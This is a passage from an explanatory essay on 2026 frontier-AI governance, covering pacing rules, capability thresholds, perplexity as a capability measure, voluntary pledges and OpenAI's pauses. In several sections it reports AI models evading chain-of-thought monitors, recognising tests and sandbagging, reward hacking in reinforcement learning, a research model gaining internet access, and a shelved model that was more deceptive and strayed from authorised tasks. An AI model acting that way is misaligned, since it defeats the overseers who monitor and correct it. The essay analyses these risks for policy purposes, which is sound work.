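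Amodei's version is also more open to interpretation. It covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant. Regulators would need an agreed measure of capability. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, which requires distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, a problem the AI Futures Project hoped to avoid.

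### The bill that leaked in October

Six weeks before the second essay, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The leaked bill differs from the essay on three important points.

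| | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need no licence | Work for the government or hold a licence from it |
| Blocking a model | The government must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The government may act against an unacceptable risk through a set administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

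Anthropic had already called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. In his essay, Amodei also moves towards the critics on the other two points. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to regulate frontier AI and that following the rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. But an essay commits Anthropic to much less than a bill would, and the revised text will be better evidence of what the company wants.

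Two Republicans in Congress, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, have also introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Democratic support. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties resemble the first of Amodei's principles and part of the second. Unlike Amodei, the sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state laws.

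### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation in its favour, often by raising costs for smaller competitors. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, believes the large AI companies are attempting this. One proposal he criticises would apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, so the rules would also cover developers far behind the frontier.

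A higher threshold would spare those developers, but it would protect less each year as methods improved, like the training limits in MIRI's treaty. So a government that wants to control dangerous abilities will eventually have to cover small developers too.

Some pacing rules would favour large companies. Google can easily afford to host evaluators and write risk assessments, whereas a start-up may struggle. The 70 percent share for outside customers could hurt a new laboratory even more, because a company with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle. A waiting period would instead most hurt the company with the best model and give the others time to catch up, so a leader would be unlikely to propose it purely to protect its position. Parekh reports that Amodei's outline would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

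Sacks also questions the companies' motives. In September he suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had drawn attention to the dangers of AI, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if he were right, the rules could still be good. His more substantial challenge is to ask why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

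Amodei replies that one company's defection would endanger the public, however careful the others were. He also says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's help. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives him some support, since a leader that becomes slightly more cautious on its own may lose to a more reckless rival. Häggström, who is far more worried about AI than Sacks is, still thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. The race model is consistent with his view, because in the earlier example full restraint by the leader reduced the danger, although the leader lost the race.

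### Losing ground to China

Critics also fear that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to distil or copy. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If China came too close, the US could speed up again.

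If the US has only a year to spare, six waits of 60 days would use up nearly all of it, so the longer waits that would satisfy critics like Häggström may be impossible unless China joins in. Minimum compute shares could use up most of the year while AI was still fairly weak, and American companies might then have to speed up just as AI became most dangerous. A waiting period or a good risk ceiling would make better use of the year.

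Amodei would protect the American lead with stricter export controls on chips, limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres, better security and a crackdown on distillation. The better these measures worked, the weaker the argument that an American slowdown also slows China would be. If they worked perfectly, Chinese companies would get nothing from American models, and slowing American development would have no further effect on Chinese progress. Counting the full benefit of both the measures and the slowdown would therefore be a mistake. Security would still help during a slowdown, because it would stop Chinese companies from taking what American companies had already built.

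The AI Futures Project also argues that racing might give China superhuman AI soon after the US developed it, because American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security could leave the US with a larger lead in the end. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its security, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

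### Political misuse and the power to impose the rules

A government that can block AI training can also use that power against companies it dislikes. The AI Futures Project thinks minimum compute shares are the rule least open to this abuse, because they apply equally to every frontier company and auditors can count compute. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators would have a clear rule to check its conduct against. A ceiling on risk depends on an assessor's judgement, which a company would find very hard to prove was biased.

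Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The leaked bill offered companies stronger protection by making the government first convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That proof may come too late, especially if the danger comes from a model still in training. A court could instead review a decision to block a model soon after it took effect, so that the company got a hearing while the block stayed in place.

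It is also unclear whether the American government could impose any of these rules today. The AI Futures Project believes the government could do so with little preparation, but accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress. A critic replying on the project's blog argues that no existing law gives the government this power and that Congress would take too long to pass one.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. In interviews with Stanton, Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan said some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate, while Steven Cohen of Columbia University said he expects Trump to veto whatever passes. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

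## Capability thresholds that require proof of safeguards

Amodei's last principle, that companies shouldn't build more capable models until safety and security improve to match, is older than the debate about pacing. AI companies have published rules of this kind since 2023. Under these rules, a developer works as fast as it likes until a model reaches a capability threshold, a measured level of ability. The developer must then stop unless it can show that certain safeguards work.

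For example, a company might test whether a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If it could, the company would have to protect the model from theft and show that its filters block requests for such help before releasing it or training a stronger one. Like a waiting period, the rule places little burden on companies if AI improves slowly.

### Company frameworks since 2023

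Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It loosely followed laboratory biosafety rules, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower, and would stop developing a model if it rated that remaining risk as critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

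These thresholds have sometimes changed what a company did. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model under the stricter protections of its third safety level. Those protections already existed, so Anthropic didn't have to stop. The case is harder when a model reaches a threshold before anyone has built the required safeguards.

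In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Both changes reduce the risk of losing to a less careful rival, which can happen in the race model when only the leader is cautious.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI now wants all frontier developers to adopt the same thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed the principles that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more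 capable.

The first principle goes further than the older frameworks, which mostly dealt with particular dangers such as weapons and hacking. Altman and Brockman would limit even an AI with exactly the goals its makers intended, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People supervising such an AI would have to rely on its own account of what it was doing.

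The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. One of the main methods today is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This works only if the model does its important thinking in writing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, and models to notice more often that someone is testing them. He suggests that developers stay below a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

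In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

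Downes's commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair to the current proposal, since a company could sign it today without changing its behavior. OpenAI has been more specific about how to measure progress.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Researchers can test a model on text that it didn't see in training and record the probability, p, that it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A lower loss or perplexity means that the model predicted the text better.

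Suppose a model reads a line of code and gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that come next. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

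Developers usually measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. During reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practises tasks such as programming, and the training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for perplexity as a shared measure and published OpenAI's own results on code that the company had kept out of training. The results are log-perplexities, another name for the loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, gives scores of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

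If these scores are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen only from about 2.7 to 2.1 since GPT-3.5, so small differences can matter a lot. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, where perplexity is about 2, but he doesn't propose this range as the limit.

Perplexity sums up a broad range of ability in one number, and models don't reach a perfect score on it as they do on ordinary tests. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may help them anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test for. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well if they had the same loss, and that some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain level. But the models it compared had the same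 design, tokenizer and training text, whereas a limit shared by several companies would have to cover models that differ in all three.

Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked after OpenAI published its scores. A loss limit of 0.7 would therefore block an unknown set of abilities. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable models are compared with people, and loss is a poor measure of that. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next token for years, including models that were much worse than people at most jobs.

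### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it.

One difficulty is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores aren't comparable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because OpenAI tests on its own code while Anthropic uses its own data and units. Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the gap doesn't show that Claude is far ahead.

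Even a shared test would need some adjustment. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 1, while the one that splits it into 130 has a loss per token of 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI's defenders replied to Davidmanheim that such adjustments are easy.

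The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that testing on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers now concentrate on code in training. Ivanov tested this on 19 freely downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that measuring perplexity on code, web pages or other text made little difference. So companies could probably agree on a fair way to measure loss.

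The ability that models gain after pretraining is harder to deal with. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI made its early reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning to an existing base model. That would explain why o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on a model's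 capabilities, but no upper bound.

Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have done little to slow the company in that period, but it would do more now because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

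Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among the models he studied, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same held at the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown may be smaller than that. OpenAI gained the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in 11 months, which would take more than three years at 6.9 points a year. All of Ivanov's models already had reasoning training, so his figure leaves out the jump from introducing it, and another such invention could bring another jump.

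### A push towards reinforcement learning

A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to change how they train. Kaplan expects them to combine smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, and perhaps to continue text prediction but call it reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, and a mistake in how a task awards points can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task.

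His evidence comes from four recent Claude models that went through later training together. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to realise it was being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would produce the same result. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Four models from one company can't settle the question, especially when that company is arguing against a limit on pretraining.

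OpenAI worries about the opposite danger because it has found that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that a recent Anthropic model controls its written reasoning better than earlier ones when asked to. He expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. If both companies are right, a limit on pretraining alone would protect monitoring but encourage riskier training, so any limit should probably cover the finished model as well.

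### Compute, perplexity or a set of tests

Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws assume that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs, and that companies were turning to other methods. The other main candidate is a score that combines many tests, such as the index Kaplan uses.

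| | Training compute | Perplexity | Composite of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Arithmetic used to train a model | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | How well a finished model performs on many tasks |
| Who can check it | Inspectors with records of chips and electricity | Auditors with access to the base model and unseen text | Anyone for a public model, or evaluators inside the company for an unreleased one |
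| How a company could evade a limit | Use more efficient methods, or spend the compute on experiments and training data | Make predictions worse in ways that later training repairs | Hold back a model's ability during tests |

Compute is the easiest of these to check from outside, but the thresholds are already out of date. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ that EconoTimes gave for leading models. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier for years without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish's disclosure weakens David Sacks's objection that a threshold at that level would burden developers far behind the frontier,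 since some frontier models may be only a few times above it.

Perplexity accounts for better methods, but a company can worsen its model's perplexity at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. Kaplan mentions changing the last stage of pretraining, adding a second training objective and formatting the test text differently from the training text. More crudely, a company could make its model put a tenth of its probability on a meaningless token, then discard that token whenever it appears. Every real token's probability would fall by a tenth, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would go from 0.761 to 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's, but the model would be just as useful. Auditors would easily spot this, but they might miss subtler versions. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures.

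A composite score comes closest to measuring what a model can do. Kaplan argues that companies wanting a low score would have to sell a worse product or deceive the testers. This is less reassuring for models a company uses only internally, because it could give testers a weakened version while its staff used a stronger one. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, so a threshold that applied only at release would miss the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which should help if the evaluators can test the version that staff use.

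Composite scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a range of 151.3 to 155.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro a range of 153.0 to 157.2. If the threshold had been 154, regulators couldn't have said confidently whether either model had reached it. Results depend on the test setup too. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models only in their public configuration.

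Kaplan would use loss as an early warning and have companies also track a composite score, test whether models can evade their monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers that a threshold is supposed to prevent. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures. It would be sensible to use compute to decide which developers must submit to testing, and the test results to decide which must stop. However, more measures would give companies more results to dispute.

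### Setting a limit before the safeguards exist

Companies know roughly how to keep a model from helping a terrorist, by guarding it against theft and blocking dangerous requests. But nobody knows which safeguards are enough for an AI that might deceive the people overseeing it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, says we don't know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume development, and are unlikely to find out soon.

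If he's right, a threshold that required such evidence would amount to a halt. A halt might be justified, but companies don't think they are agreeing to one, and they would be under great pressure to accept weaker evidence once they reached the threshold. A developer would normally present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its system is safe enough to proceed. Pachocki wants shared standards for challenging these arguments to find their weaknesses. But if companies judge their own safety cases, the threshold will probably delay them only until they can produce a plausible one.

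The best argument for basing the first threshold on monitoring is that it's easier to tell when an existing safeguard is failing than to know what should replace it. Testers can instruct a model to attempt forbidden tasks in secret and count how many attempts a chain-of-thought monitor catches. If it catches all 300 out of 300, they can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of such attempts, because a monitor that missed 1 percent would catch all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 attempts with no misses.

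These figures apply only to the kinds of attempts the testers thought of, and only if the model really tried. A model that recognised the test could deliberately let the monitor catch it. So a failed test would be a strong reason to stop, but a pass would be much weaker evidence that it was safe to continue.

A limit also needs a margin, because models improve in steps. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. That step is larger than the width of Pachocki's range, 0.68 to 0.7, so one new model could skip the range. Developers can measure loss during pretraining and stop partway through, but they can't measure how well a finished model evades its monitors until they have built it.

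Stein-Perlman objects more generally to limiting models but not research. Companies would keep finding better methods while they waited, so they could advance very quickly once the limit rose. A rival that stole those methods could advance just as quickly without waiting for the limit to rise. He would rather limit the compute that companies use or delay their use of new models, much as the AI Futures Project's pacing rules would. Those rules don't require anyone to prove that a model is safe, but they also don't guarantee that development stops when it becomes dangerous.

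Davidmanheim would first stop all training until developers agree on the rules. OpenAI's proposal lets training continue while they negotiate, which may leave them little time. At the rate that *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates for OpenAI's models since February, successors to the unreleased November model could enter Pachocki's range in about two and a half months and pass through it in four.

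## Voluntary commitments among AI companies

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would depend on its rivals keeping a promise that no law requires them to keep. AI companies have been promising restraint since 2018, and their behaviour in 2026 gives some indication of how reliable such promises are.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The company defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

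In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the second team's withdrawal reduces the danger most when the third team is far behind. If enmity is 0.5 and the second and third teams are 0.1 and 0.4 behind the leader, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. But if the third team is only 0.12 behind, it falls only to 76 percent. The leading American companies have lately been within about two months of each other, so one withdrawal would probably achieve little.

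The promise in OpenAI's charter was also vague. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the charter does not define a safety-conscious project or specify how close to AGI one had to be. OpenAI would have had to judge a competitor both ahead and trustworthy, though every company has reason to think it is more careful than its competitors.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way OpenAI had given itself the right incentives. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI published new principles without the promise in April 2026.

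### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different arrangement in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). If one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every company stops work on similar models. As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
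3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

The companies' own safety frameworks do not include a commitment to stop when another company fails a test. A company that stops alone after a failed test may lose its position to a rival, which gives it a reason to test less rigorously or interpret the results generously. If every company stops, it loses much less by being honest. A company that was falling behind might even welcome its own failure, since the leaders would have to stop too.

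Sharing the results also makes false alarms more disruptive and dangerous capabilities harder to miss. Suppose five companies each test a new model, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent, and any false alarm stops all five companies. But if all five models have the same dangerous capability and each test has a 20 percent chance of missing it, the chance that every test misses it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. Real tests would tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller. Still, the scheme would need a quick way to recheck a failed test, or companies would soon lose patience with it.

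The companies would also have to agree on which models count as similar, and they may not want to share enough about their methods to do so.

### The antitrust problem

A coordinated pause might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they normally treat agreements to limit output as automatically illegal, whatever their purpose. A coordinated pause might count as one, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

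Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | High, and a court might condemn it automatically |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the companies use | Considerable, but easier to defend |
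| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause works better if companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but that these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The AI companies' lawyers could cite another case, about televised college football. There the court declined to treat an agreement as automatically illegal, because sports teams can't offer games without agreeing on some rules. Felstead thinks judges might also be more lenient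 about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that competing AI companies can work together lawfully and benefit their customers if they follow the right procedures.

Even a company that expected to win an antitrust case might not want to spend years in court. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the federal government's view, and a company that lost could owe three times the damage. The International Center for Law & Economics has told the American antitrust agencies that the harm from this kind of uncertainty is hard to see because it consists of collaborations that companies never begin. The agencies are considering new guidance on when competitors may cooperate, which would help but wouldn't bind the states. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order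 a pause whenever models pass certain thresholds, though the pause would then no longer be voluntary.

Antitrust law explains well why AI companies have not signed a contract to pause development, but it does not justify inaction. Courts do not find an agreement merely because companies watch each other and act alike. A company could pause on its own and let outside evaluators confirm this publicly, leaving its rivals free to follow, though it would have no assurance that they would.

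Companies can also cooperate in ways that don't limit output. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The main shortcoming, Felstead notes, is that neither company tested the other's unreleased models.

### Three public pledges

The companies' best-known joint pledges largely avoid the antitrust problem because none of them requires companies to stop together.

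| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Main duties | Assess severe risks and publish a safety framework | Monitor models, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review compliance | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, and be able to shut models down |
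| Deadline | February 2025 for the frameworks | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Who checks | Mainly the company itself | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | Independent evaluators where appropriate, and national authorities where they have set standards |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Seoul commitments come closest to a promise to pause. Each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that finds its thresholds inconvenient can raise them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the think tank CSIS, counts the Seoul commitments among the two least restrictive. Unlike most of the others, they also lack protection for whistleblowers.

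The White House Accord has the firmest dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the six companies' commitments. By 31 December each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

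The auditors will also work for the companies they audit. A company that dislikes an auditor's criticism can look for a more lenient one next time, unless someone else has to approve the choice. Amodei's outline for legislation would address this by having evaluators work for the government or hold a licence from it.

According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. It could be a useful one if the auditors publish their findings, since a company with no legal duty to comply may still want to avoid a bad report.

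The Paris Call covers some things that the accord leaves out. The developers that signed it promise to have a way of shutting down models during training and internal use as well as after release, and the governments that signed promise confidential channels for whistleblowers (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The text gives no rule for when a company should shut a model down. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

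The list of signatories has changed since the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The US, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. Three Chinese developers, including the company now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, but no Chinese company has signed either 2026 pledge.

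In the race model, a minimum level of safety works only if every team keeps to it and can tell that the others do too. Some competitors have not made these pledges, and most of those that have judge their own compliance.

Lawsuits may be a stronger penalty than anything in the pledges. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and that the plaintiffs argue the AI's autonomy is no excuse. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If courts make companies pay for what their agents do, carelessness will cost companies more than caution, at least for accidents that leave survivors who can sue.

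### Pauses at OpenAI

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, published a letter asking all AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter. No company paused, Felstead writes, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

OpenAI has since paused several times for its own reasons. Axios reported that, according to Sam Altman, the Hugging Face hack in July had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access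 and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

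OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, and they show that a leading company can stop its most important work at short notice, which matters for every proposal that would someday require a halt. But the pauses were short enough that a company could make them and still race. The ones in August and September lasted 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of the company's training, whereas Amodei thinks safety research needs an extra year or two. The replacement for the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks longer than planned.

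The pauses also came after things had gone wrong. OpenAI acted after the Hugging Face hack, but Duball cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic had promised to pause even if its rivals did not, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. In a June essay, which Felstead discusses, the company argued that a unilateral pause would change who was ahead without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. It added that if the pause let the least careful developers catch up, everyone might be less safe.

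Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. For a pause to be credible, it wants well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The companies would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Whether a conditional promise can work depends on what a company wants most. Suppose a company assigns a value of 10 to everyone pausing, 8 to winning while all the others pause, 4 to everyone racing, and 0 to pausing while somebody else races. It values a pause by everyone above winning because it would rather be safe than first. If p is the probability that all its rivals stop, pausing is worth 10p and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so the company should pause if p is above two-thirds. If it has two rivals that decide independently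 and are equally reliable, it must be about 82 percent sure that each will stop. With five, it must be about 92 percent sure of each. Companies are unlikely to be that confident without inspections.

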